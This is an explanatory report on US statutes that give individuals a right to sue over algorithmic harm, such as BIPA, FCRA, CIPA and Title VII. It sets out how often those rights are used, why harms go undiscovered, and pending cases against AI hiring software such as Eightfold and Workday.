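# Why private rights of action against algorithmic harm go largely unused

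## What is a private right of action, and who has one against algorithmic harm?

A private right of action lets an individual, and not only a government agency, sue over a violation of a statute. Without one, an injured person can complain to the authorities but generally cannot sue under that law. Algorithmic harm is injury from automated collection, scoring, ranking, surveillance or generated output, such as when a tenant is wrongly refused a flat because of a screening score, or a shop camera scans a customer's face without consent. In the United States, people harmed in these ways mostly have to rely on statutes on credit reporting, wiretapping, biometric data and discrimination, which contain a private right of action. Most violations of these laws never lead to a claim, though a few of the statutes have produced thousands of suits.

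The alternative is public enforcement, in which a regulator or attorney general acts in place of the injured person. The public body chooses which violations to pursue, pays for the case and usually keeps the penalty for the state. Many statutes allow both routes, which lawyers call hybrid enforcement. *Private Rights of Action in US Privacy Legislation* (2024), from IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, puts the federal government's share of lawsuits enforcing federal laws at only 3%. That figure covers every kind of federal law and leaves out whatever agencies achieve by warning or negotiation.

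Advocates of private suits argue that agencies cannot keep up and that their priorities shift with elections. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, points to federal action against data brokers between 2021 and 2024, much of which the next administration reversed in 2025. The law professor Lauren Henry Scholz, in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022), adds that private plaintiffs bring money and information that regulators lack, and that the chance to be heard matters in itself when the injury is to a person's dignity. Opponents answer that private suits produce too much enforcement, enrich lawyers and end in confidential settlements. Much of this dispute depends on whether the injured person is the one most likely to notice the violation, an assumption IAPP lists among the supporters' arguments. That is plausible for an unwanted phone call but much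 less so for a score in a database the person has never seen.

A private right of action also differs from an ordinary tort claim. Torts are civil wrongs, such as negligence or defamation, that courts have defined case by case. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused a loss that the court recognizes, and the award is based on that loss. If an employer makes workers clock in by fingerprint without asking for their consent, the workers have lost no money, and a negligence claim would probably fail. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) creates a duty to get consent and sets the damages for breaking it.

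That price is an example of statutory damages, a sum fixed by law for each violation and owed without proof of financial loss. Four more terms recur in any account of these suits:

- Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff in a US federal court show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.
- A class action is one suit on behalf of many people with the same claim.
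- Fee-shifting is a rule that makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers, where the American default is that each side pays its own.
- An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually with a ban on class actions.

### Seven statutes and what they pay

The sums below come from the Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Right of action* for BIPA, California's *Penal Code section 637.2* for the state's wiretap law, and the U.S. Code for the five federal laws.

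| Statute | What it forbids | Who may sue | Sum | Does the loser pay the plaintiff's lawyers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA (Illinois, 2008) | Collecting or disclosing fingerprints, voiceprints, or eye, hand or face scans without consent; selling them at all | Any person aggrieved | Per violation: $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if greater | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA, 1970) | Breaking duties on the accuracy, use and disclosure of consumer reports | The consumer concerned | Willful: actual damages or $100 to $1,000, plus punitive damages. Negligent: actual damages only | Yes |
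| Federal Wiretap Act (1968) | Intercepting, disclosing or using private communications without authority | Any person whose communication it was | The greater of actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages ($10,000 or $100 a day, whichever is more); punitive damages possible | Yes |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA, 1967) | Intercepting or recording confidential communications without consent | Any person injured | $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, whichever is greater | No such clause in section 637.2 |
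| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, section 1810 (1978) | Official electronic surveillance without legal authority, and use of its results | Any person under surveillance, except foreign powers and certain of their agents | Actual damages, with a minimum of $10,000 or $1,000 a day for US persons and $1,000 or $100 a day for others, whichever is greater; plus punitive damages | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Credit discrimination by race, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age and some other grounds | The applicant | Actual damages, plus punitive damages up to $10,000; for a class, punitive damages up to $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less | Yes |
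| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin | The person aggrieved, after a charge to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | No fixed sum: back pay, and for intentional discrimination further damages capped at $50,000 to $300,000 by employer size | At the court's discretion |

Small differences in wording matter a great deal when many people have the same claim. Suppose a company wrongs 10,000 people once each. It would owe $10 million for negligent breaches of BIPA, $50 million for CIPA violations, and $100 million for Wiretap Act violations if the court awarded everyone the full statutory sum. Willful breaches of FCRA would cost it between $1 million and $10 million. A lender that broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would owe the same 10,000 people at most $500,000 in punitive damages, or $50 each, plus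 any actual loss they could prove. A March 1976 memo in the Ford Library, on the bill that introduced these credit caps, gives the same figures as the current U.S. Code. Inflation has since cut their value by more than four fifths.

Under FCRA, the damages a consumer can recover depend on the defendant's state of mind. The U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* lets a consumer who shows a willful breach collect without proving a loss. A consumer who shows only negligence has to prove one, which is difficult when the harm is a worse score or a job offer that never came. The right to sue also doesn't cover every duty in the act. A person refused credit, work or housing because of a consumer report is entitled to an adverse action notice, which says so and names the agency that supplied the report. In *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a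 2003 amendment leaves enforcement of that duty to public agencies, and most courts have agreed. People who never get the notice therefore generally cannot sue over it.

Title VII has a different gap. According to the U.S. Code, its capped damages are available only for intentional discrimination, not for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on a protected group. Disparate impact is the natural theory against a hiring algorithm because the employer may not have known that the software disfavored anyone. An applicant who wins on that theory can obtain an order to hire, back pay and perhaps lawyers' fees, but no emotional distress or punitive damages.

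Legislatures keep expanding and narrowing these remedies. Congress raised the minimum damages for US persons under section 1810 tenfold in April 2024, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Civil liability*. That August, Illinois narrowed its remedy, so a company that repeatedly takes the same biometric from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, with one recovery. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 690, which narrows CIPA. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), the bill ends private suits over websites and apps under the act's rules on "pen registers", devices that log whom a person contacts but not what they say, and it reaches back two years. The legal news service Law360 reported that the governor asked legislators to extend the ban to other website tracking claims. Private suits under the rest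 of CIPA remain possible.

An earlier retreat shows why statutory damages provoke this response. In 2003 Congress barred shops from printing a card's expiration date, or more than its last five digits, on a customer's receipt. Many merchants shortened the number but left the date. Hundreds of suits followed, and Congress found that none of them alleged harm to any consumer's identity. In 2008 it declared that merchants who had made only this mistake up to then had not acted willfully. The declaration also covered pending cases, so plaintiffs could lose their right to a fixed sum while still in court.

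### Laws that leave the individual out

Most of the newer privacy statutes give no private right of action. Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *Private Rights of Action for Data Privacy*, a January 2024 memo for a Vermont legislator, found none in the vast majority of state privacy laws. Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut expressly rule one out. Their attorneys general can seek civil penalties, up to $20,000 per violation in Colorado and $7,500 in Virginia, but a resident whose data a company misused cannot sue under the act. Colorado and Connecticut also bar residents from suing for these violations under the state's general consumer protection law.

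California is a partial exception. Its comprehensive privacy act lets individuals sue only over data breaches, for $100 to $750 per person per incident, and a business can avoid these statutory damages by curing the violation within 30 days of a complaint. As of May 2024, IAPP counted no other comprehensive state privacy law with a private right. In 2023 Washington passed a narrower law, covering health data, that lets consumers sue over violations. According to the clinic, Illinois got its broad right because BIPA passed unanimously in 2008, before businesses had reason to pay attention. By 2021 the right was contentious enough that a Florida privacy bill failed over it. The House and governor supported a private right, the Senate removed it, and neither chamber gave way.

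Some federal laws have the same gap. The Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices and has served as a substitute for a general privacy statute, does not let consumers sue, and neither does the health-privacy law HIPAA. Courts once read private rights into statutes that did not mention them, but the Supreme Court has largely stopped doing so. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it held that individuals cannot sue to enforce federal rules against disparate impact in programs that receive federal money. If a hospital's triage software disadvantages a patient by race and no one intended it to, the patient cannot sue under those rules.

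### Naming, blaming, claiming

Even a person with a clear statutory right must go through several steps before a court awards anything. The standard account of the early steps comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes: Naming, Blaming, Claiming* (1980–81), by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, begins with injuries that nobody has noticed. Its example is a population living downwind from a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and do not yet know it.

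Naming happens when people recognize that an experience has injured them. Blaming follows when they attribute the injury to someone's fault, rather than to bad luck or their own failings, which makes it a grievance. Claiming means taking the grievance to the party held responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, wholly or in part, the claim becomes a dispute, and only some disputes reach a lawyer or a court. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argued that most of the injuries that drop out do so in the early steps, where no institution keeps a record. Court files are therefore a poor measure of how many injuries there were.

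The model fits algorithmic harm well and shows why plaintiffs have difficulty. A rejected tenant may not know that a score led to the rejection, or that the score was based on a stranger's eviction record, which is a failure of naming. If the tenant does suspect the score, the landlord is the obvious one to blame, but a screening company the tenant has never heard of may have made the error. Naming and blaming together make up harm discovery, which means learning that a harm occurred and who caused it.

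The statutes differ in how much time they give people to discover a violation and act on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement provisions*, a person must normally file a Title VII charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the discriminatory act, or 300 if they first went to a state agency. They then have 90 days to sue once the EEOC gives notice that it has dropped the charge or taken no action. FCRA allows two years from the day the consumer discovers the violation, but never more than five from the violation itself. The Wiretap Act allows two years from when the victim first has, in the U.S. Code's words, "a reasonable opportunity to discover the violation", with no outer limit. On paper, then, a job applicant screened out by an algorithm has less time to find out under Title VII than victims have under the other two laws.

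A case can still fail after a person decides to claim. The law may give the person no right to sue, as in Colorado. An arbitration clause, perhaps one accepted with a click, may take the case out of court. If the case stays in court and the court is federal, the plaintiff has to establish standing, which is hard where the only injury is the violation itself. During evidence disclosure, the court-supervised stage when each side must hand over documents and data, the plaintiff needs records of how the system worked that only the defendant holds. The cost of all this matters from the start, because a lawyer paid from the winnings will estimate them before agreeing to file. Scholz wants fee-shifting and larger sums because she thinks a right nobody can afford to use serves neither regulators nor victims.

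In a class action, one plaintiff, or a lawyer looking for one, can identify the injury and bring a claim for thousands of people who haven't noticed it, so a claim no longer depends on each of them discovering the harm. Many of the cases that get this far then settle. IAPP notes that settlements usually come with nondisclosure agreements, so even these violations may leave little public record.

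## How often are these rights used?

Filings are the easiest stage of a claim to count because lawsuits leave a public record, while settlements may not. Most published counts come from companies that sell litigation data, law firms that defend businesses, and legislators who want to change the law. The defense firms and legislators have reasons to stress large numbers. Some counts tally suits, while others tally the businesses sued or only class actions. Still, the totals for three statutes are in the hundreds or thousands of cases a year, so the claim that these rights go largely unused needs some qualification.

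### Credit reports

Plaintiffs file the most suits under FCRA. Shipkevich PLLC's *December 2025 Litigation Update* reports that WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer litigation, counted 8,369 FCRA suits in 2025. The legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor puts the increase over 2024 at 37.4%, which implies about 6,100 suits in 2024. *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (Anthony and DiPasquale, 2026) reports WebRecon's count of 894 FCRA suits for May. That was 8.2% fewer than in April, but the total for January to May was 42.8% higher than in the same months of 2025. If that increase holds for the rest of the year, 2026 will end with about 12,000 suits.

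Data from a second company, Lex Machina, which analyzes court records, point the same way, showing that consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* attributes the rise to credit reporting and telemarketing disputes, and reports that Lex Machina expects further growth as AI tools cause more grievances.

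Nearly all FCRA suits concern one person. In December 2025, class actions made up 1.3% of FCRA filings (about 10 of 749), compared with 68% of filings under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls. WebRecon tracks suits under these two laws and the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, and about 44% of the people who sued under any of the three that month had sued before. Its 2025 figures for the three laws add up to 15,713, but it counted only 13,620 suits, so many plaintiffs must have relied on more than one law. Credit reporting may therefore be a side issue in some of the 8,369 FCRA suits.

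### Fingerprints and faces

BIPA suits are fewer but bigger. The best-known count covers only class actions and comes from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies against them. An earlier Legal Newsline article gives 57 for 2017 and 321 for 2019, and Legal Newsline (2026) reports 362 in 2022, 417 in 2023 and 427 in 2024. In 2025, the first full year after Illinois narrowed the damages, the number fell to 150, a drop of 65% (Legal Newsline misstates it as nearly 185%). Filings sped up slightly late in that year, from 107 in the first nine months to 43 in the last three.

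Comparing 150 BIPA suits directly with 8,369 FCRA suits would be misleading, because one class action can cover a whole workforce. Gerald Maatman of Duane Morris told Legal Newsline that plaintiffs' lawyers now target groups of more than 1,000 people. If all 150 suits were that large, they would cover at least 150,000 people, many times the number of FCRA plaintiffs, though very few of those people would have taken any step themselves.

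The suits concern a narrow range of conduct. For years most of them accused employers of collecting fingerprints through time clocks without written consent. Later ones were about voiceprints, cameras that watch truck drivers in their cabs, and face scans of shoppers at Target and Home Depot. In 2025 baseball fans sued the Chicago Cubs over alleged face scans at Wrigley Field, which the club denies making. In all these cases the alleged violation is the collection itself, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show that a machine misidentified anyone or made a bad decision about them.

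### Website trackers

The most quoted figure for CIPA is that suits over website tracking rose from about 600 to nearly 4,000 after early 2025. It comes from supporters of SB 690, the reform that California's governor signed in September 2026. InfoLawGroup's *One Claim Down?* traces it to what they told an Assembly committee. Law Firm Alliance's *SB 690 Moves Forward Amid Surge in California CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* reports that Senator Anna Caballero, the bill's author, said there were 600 cases when she wrote it and 4,000 by the 2026 hearing.

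Accounts differ on which suits the figure of 4,000 counts. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA* (2026) describes them as CIPA website tracking suits in general. Rijo's *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (2026) describes them as suits under the pen-register section alone. The difference matters because SB 690 ends private website suits only under that section. The two descriptions may be close in practice, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) found that the wiretapping section featured less in this litigation and the recording section much less. Plaintiffs also often plead pen-register and wiretapping claims together.

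Other counts are harder to reconcile with a starting point of 600 suits. According to an April 2025 Senate committee analysis quoted in the National Law Review, lawyers had used CIPA to sue over 1,500 businesses in the previous 18 months. Later that year, Caballero put the number at more than 1,700, with four law firms responsible for most of the suits (National Law Review, 2025). Both counts could be consistent with 600 suits if the average suit named two or three businesses, or if the 600 covered only one section of CIPA or a shorter period.

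A fourth count, in the law firm Stinson's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* (2026), found just over 200 online privacy suits nationwide in 2023 and nearly 4,000 in 2024, under any law. If that is right, the surge came before the date from which SB 690's supporters start their count. The paper also counted 3,512 different defendants in online tracking cases over the three years to 2025. That is fewer than the number of suits in the first two years, which suggests that plaintiffs sued some companies repeatedly. The safest conclusion is that Californians and others have brought thousands of tracking suits since 2023, but the sixfold growth since early 2025 is much less certain.

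Court filings are also only part of this activity. Baker Donelson, another law firm, estimates that companies received tens of thousands of CIPA demand letters before any suit was filed, and Fenwick reports many thousands of arbitrations. These are claims too, but public counts rarely include them.

Fenwick's history of the pen-register section shows how much its use depended on private plaintiffs. The legislature passed it in 2015, and nobody brought a civil suit under it for years. California's attorney general has always been able to enforce it but has never done so against tracking technology. Once SB 690 takes effect on January 1, 2027, only the attorney general will be able to bring such claims over websites and apps. Because the bill applies retroactively by two years, courts may dismiss many of the suits that its supporters counted.

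### How many violations lead to a suit?

No one knows how many times companies break FCRA in a year. The nearest public measure is the number of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that forwards consumers' complaints to financial companies for a response. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5,806,844 complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, or about 694 for each of the 8,369 suits.

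The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints on all subjects in 2025. Summaries of WebRecon's data put the number at about 302,000, so WebRecon's figure must leave out most of them. Dividing that figure by the number of FCRA suits gives about 36 complaints per suit, which is far too low.

The Bureau's own count has several defects that inflate the ratio:

- One submission can produce complaints about four companies, typically the three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) and the lender that supplied the data. If every submission did so, there would be about 173 submissions per suit.
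- Credit repair businesses and online advisers file complaints in bulk, and language models make this easier. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints on all subjects because they suspected fraud. One national credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these, and a company that faces complaints has an interest in finding them fraudulent.
- A mistake in a credit file isn't always a breach. FCRA requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, so a credit bureau can follow the law and still publish an error.

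Company responses can help filter out weak complaints, though only roughly. Companies closed 40% of the credit-reporting complaints they received, or about 2.1 million of them, with some relief other than money, usually a correction. Dividing by four again, in case every person named four companies, leaves about 64 people for each suit. Some of those corrections may not have followed a violation, since a company can find it cheaper to delete a disputed entry than to check it.

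Other defects push the ratio the wrong way, because complaints miss some of the people harmed. People who never learn that a report cost them a flat or a job don't complain about it. People who get an error fixed by writing to the credit bureau have no reason to go to the CFPB, and in 88% of the complaints that reached companies, the consumer reported having tried the company first. New rules may widen this gap. Since February 2026, the CFPB has warned people not to file a credit-reporting complaint until they have formally disputed the entry with the credit bureau. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects that the warnings make it harder for people to seek help (NCLC 2026). The CFPB defends its changes by saying that abuse of the system delays legitimate complaints. Even so, WebRecon's partial count of complaints was up 34.8% in the first five months of 2026.

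Complaining is free, and many people want only a corrected file, so the ratio doesn't mean that 693 out of 694 people gave up a good claim. But complaints almost never lead to compensation. Companies reported paying money in 0.02% of credit-reporting complaints in 2025, about $2.1 million in total. Some people told the Bureau that errors had kept them from getting jobs and apartments, and the main way to get paid for that kind of loss is a suit or a settlement under threat of one. Complaints to the Bureau on all subjects doubled between 2024 and 2025, almost entirely because of credit reporting, while FCRA suits rose by only 37.4%.

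FCRA should also be a favorable case for private enforcement, because consumers can read their own credit files, a federal agency invites their complaints, and defendants who lose pay the consumer's legal fees. Nobody collects complaints on this scale about hiring software or insurance scores, and people usually don't see the data or the result in those cases.

### AI in federal court opinions

Filing counts group cases by statute, so they don't show how many concern an algorithm. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) collected federal court opinions in which AI matters to the dispute. They searched the government's public database for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, which produced 727 results up to April 2026. They read each one and removed 168 in which AI was not central. The other 559 date from 2006 onward, and the yearly number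 has more than doubled since 2023.

The researchers read small batches of cases together to settle on seven categories, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. They checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Their counts appear below as shares of all 559 opinions.

| Topic | Opinions | Share | Example of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | A party filed court papers that AI had written |
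| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in its training data |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | The Federal Trade Commission sued a business over false claims about its AI |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | A user accused the dating app Bumble of scanning faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | Plaintiffs accused a railway of negligence for relying on automated track checks |
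| Discrimination and equity | 22 | 3.9% | A job applicant accused Workday's hiring software of bias against people over 40 |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 | 3.2% | Plaintiffs accused Meta of using AI to strengthen a monopoly |

In the largest group, AI was only a tool in the litigation, so those cases have little to do with algorithmic harm. Many of the intellectual property cases are disputes between companies. Data protection, harmful conduct and discrimination, the groups closest to the injuries that privacy and civil rights statutes address, account for 103 opinions in two decades. Some of those 103 are not private suits by injured people. In one discrimination case, the EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over its recruiting software.

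Yu and colleagues then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups account for 147 of its incidents, or 14.9%. Discrimination accounts for 4.7% of the 469 opinions in their comparison and 3.9% of all 559. Leaving out the opinions on AI in legal proceedings raises the share to 6.4%, still less than half the share among incidents. Failures of AI systems, at 26.4% of incidents, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance, at 8.5%, have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Intellectual property accounts for 135 opinions but only two loosely related incidents. Privacy accounts for 7.7% of both, although the two sources define it differently.

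The comparison is suggestive at best. The database depends on what people report and covers incidents worldwide, while the opinions come only from US federal courts. A single researcher matched the two sets of categories, and percentages based on 22 opinions are imprecise. Still, the direction of the gap for discrimination fits how the statutes are written, since BIPA, unlike Title VII, sets a fixed sum per violation.

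The study also misses most private enforcement. A case that settles early may produce no opinion, state court cases fall outside the database, and arbitrators don't publish there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms exclude opinions that refer only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system". They found 43 data protection opinions over twenty years, but Duane Morris counted 427 BIPA class actions in 2024 alone. Many of those were in state court, and a judge ruling on a fingerprint clock has little reason to mention artificial intelligence. Opinions are a better guide to the mix of disputes over AI than to how often people sue.

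### Which harms reach court

These counts show that plaintiffs use a few rights heavily, against a few kinds of conduct. FCRA plaintiffs sue over credit files, BIPA plaintiffs over biometrics taken without consent, and CIPA plaintiffs over website trackers. The broader growth in litigation also comes from a few kinds of claims. *Consumer Cases Drive Class Action Spike, Report Says* (Kang, 2026) reports Lex Machina's finding that federal class actions rose sharply in 2025, after nearly a decade of stability, because of claims over data breaches, digital commerce and online accessibility.

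Few of these cases challenge an automated decision. The most common credit-reporting complaint to the CFPB is about wrong information in the file, followed by improper use of reports. If FCRA suits resemble the complaints, most of them challenge the data that goes into a score rather than the scoring method. Such suits can help someone who lost an apartment because of a wrong entry, but not someone with an accurate file whom a badly designed model ranks too low.

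According to Yu and colleagues, plaintiffs tend to sue over an earlier step, such as how a company collected data or described its product, even when the harm comes at the end of the process. The law on those earlier steps is clearer or provides statutory damages, and the plaintiff doesn't have to explain how the system works. Excluding cases about AI in legal proceedings, only 39 opinions in their collection concern systems that predict, score or decide. One involved MiDAS, software that flagged Michigan unemployment claims as possible fraud. Suits of that kind appear in federal opinions a few times a year, while consumers file more than 8,000 suits a year under FCRA.

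## Do people find out that they were harmed?

Some violations are easy to see. A worker who presses a finger to a time clock every morning knows that the employer collects fingerprints, and a lawyer with a web browser can check whether a site sends data to a tracking company. Most BIPA and CIPA suits concern conduct like this. Harm from an automated decision is harder to notice, because the person sees only the result, perhaps a refusal email, and can think of several innocent reasons for it. They then depend on someone else to tell them about the harm.

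The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to notify the people they turn down. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not require the government to tell most of the people it watches.

### Notices, files and disputes under FCRA

Suppose a tenant-screening company puts a stranger's eviction on an applicant's report, and the landlord turns the applicant down. The U.S. Code sets out duties that should reveal the mistake, with extra duties for employers. In the table below, a consumer reporting agency is a company that compiles reports on people for others to use, such as a credit bureau or a background-check firm.

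| When | Who must act | What the person should get | Can the person sue over a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an employer obtains a report | Employer | A separate written disclosure and the chance to refuse permission | Yes |
| Before an employer rejects someone because of a report | Employer | A copy of the report and a summary of rights | Yes |
| After any refusal based on a report | Lender, insurer, landlord or employer | The adverse action notice | No, according to most courts |
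| When the person asks | Consumer reporting agency | The contents of the file and their sources | Yes |
| After the person disputes an entry | Consumer reporting agency | A free recheck, normally within 30 days, and the result | Yes |
| After the agency passes the dispute on | Company that supplied the entry | An investigation of its own | Yes |

"Yes" means that Congress created a right to sue, but a federal court may still dismiss a suit for lack of standing under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Spokeo* (2016) and *TransUnion* (2021).

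For the tenant, the process starts with the notice, which must give the agency's name and contact details, state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and describe the tenant's rights to a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute errors. The tenant requests the file, sees the eviction and disputes it. The agency then has 30 days to check the entry with its source, or up to 45 if the tenant sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify, and send the result in writing within five business days. A tenant who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file.

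A consumer can sue a lender or other company that supplied a wrong entry to a credit bureau only if the company failed to investigate properly after the bureau passed on the dispute. Someone who complains only to the lender therefore cannot bring that claim.

The procedure works much better for a wrong entry than for a bad score. The right to see one's file does not extend to credit scores or "any other risk scores or predictors". A lender that relied on a credit score has to include the score and its main factors in the notice, but the law defines credit scores as those that predict how people repay loans, so a score used by a landlord or employer probably isn't covered. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and applicants can sue lenders that don't. No federal law gives rejected tenants or job applicants a general right to reasons.

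The missing notice is the weakest point, because every later step depends on the person knowing which agency to ask. The rule against private suits comes from a 2003 amendment (15 U.S.C. 1681m(h)(8)). Congress was mainly adding a notice for borrowers who get worse terms than others, and it wrote that the provisions allowing individuals to sue would not apply to breaches of "this section". Consumers' lawyers argued that Congress meant only the new subsection. A federal trial court in Virginia agreed in *Barnette v. Brook Road* (2006), partly because the 2003 act also preserved existing liability. The appeals court in *Perry* read "section" in its ordinary sense, which covers every notice duty in section 1681m. The textual argument for *Perry* is strong, but the result is odd because the Supreme Court's leading decision on willful breaches of FCRA, *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), arose from private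 suits, begun before the amendment, over missing adverse action notices.

Job applicants keep more protection than tenants or borrowers because an employer's duty to provide the report before rejecting someone is in a section that the 2003 amendment does not change. Applicants who never got the report can sue if they find out that it existed. There is no public count of the required notices that companies fail to send.

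### Are hiring scores consumer reports?

These duties apply only if the employer used a consumer report. A suit against Eightfold AI, a California company whose software ranks job applicants, will test whether an algorithm's score counts as a consumer report. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed it as a proposed class action on January 20, 2026. *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, suggests the suit may be the first to claim that an AI hiring tool violates FCRA.

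The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) uses Eightfold's marketing and engineering posts to describe how its software scores job applicants. The software uses a language model to compare the job description with the applicant's résumé, then calculates features such as overlapping skills, the likely next job title, and similarity to people who have done well in the role. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, combines these features into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically read only the applications with high scores, and that Eightfold adds information from outside the application, including LinkedIn and GitHub profiles.

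Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two jobs at PayPal through a link whose address contained "eightfold.ai/careers", one of the few visible signs that another company was involved. She got no interview and, according to the complaint, no disclosure, no copy of any report and no chance to correct one. The complaint alleges "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected her data and ranked her, which means she has reason to think this is true but cannot yet confirm it. She told the New York Times, as quoted in the National Law Review, that she couldn't address any problems because she got no feedback.

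Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that it makes software employers use internally to analyze what applicants themselves provide. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company's next brief adds that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. Much of the dispute is therefore factual. Software that only reads a résumé the employer already has looks like a tool, but if it draws on outside profiles, it looks more like the companies Congress had in mind in 1970, which sold employers information they had collected about strangers.

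The training data complicates the question of whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. In 2024 the CFPB said in guidance that a company could count as one if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. On that view, Eightfold might qualify even if it looked up nothing about Kistler. FindLaw reports that the CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025. As Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out, the withdrawal leaves the statute unchanged, so the court will have to interpret it without the agency's guidance.

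An earlier case partly favors Eightfold. A federal magistrate judge dismissed a claim that LinkedIn's "Reference Searches", which helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant, were consumer reports (Mintz, 2015). One reason was that FCRA excludes information from a company's own dealings with the consumer, and LinkedIn's members had supplied their job histories themselves. But LinkedIn's product found possible referees, while Eightfold's rates the applicant, which is much closer to a report on whether to hire someone.

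The case moved to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled by about the start of September, according to Epstein Becker Green. If the plaintiffs win, employers using such scores would have to ask applicants' permission first and give them a copy of the report before rejecting them. Applicants would probably see their scores, because employers would have to supply the report itself and the exclusion for risk scores limits only requests for a file. The suit does not depend on proving bias, and an applicant could not tell from a score of 2 out of 5 whether the software marks down people of a certain age or race.

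### One rejection and the pattern behind it

Discrimination by an algorithm is usually a difference in rates between groups, which no single member of a group can observe. A hypothetical tool might pass 30% of applicants under 40 and 20% of older ones. The older group's rate is 67% of the younger group's, well under the 80% that federal agencies use as a rough sign of adverse impact. An older applicant has an 80% chance of rejection, compared with 70% if the tool passed both groups at 30%. A rejection is therefore only 1.14 times as likely with the biased tool, so it gives the applicant almost no evidence of discrimination.

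Suppose a hiring tool passes 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. If each outcome were independent, an applicant from the second group would be 3.8 times as likely to be rejected ten times in a row. But a weak résumé or a poor job market could easily produce the same run, and the applicant does not know which employers used the tool. Employers and software vendors hold the records that would show the disparity. With 1,000 applicants in each group, they would see 300 passes against 200, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a million times.

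In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (Gigante, 2024) explains that Mobley's own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear which tool he was challenging or whose use of it. His amended complaint added details, including a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. That July the court let the central claims go ahead. The timing suggested that no person had read the application, and Workday was the one thing the employers had in common.

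Few applicants could make the same case as Mobley, who had an unusually long run of rejections and could see the vendor's name on the application sites. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The plaintiffs also want to bring a full class action, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027 (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. Getting the data that would settle this is a separate problem that arises during evidence disclosure.

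### New York City's public audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to reveal hiring patterns that applicants cannot see. An employer using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and gives the ratio of each group's rate to the highest rate. It does not have to cover age or disability, so even full compliance would not have helped Mobley's age and disability claims.

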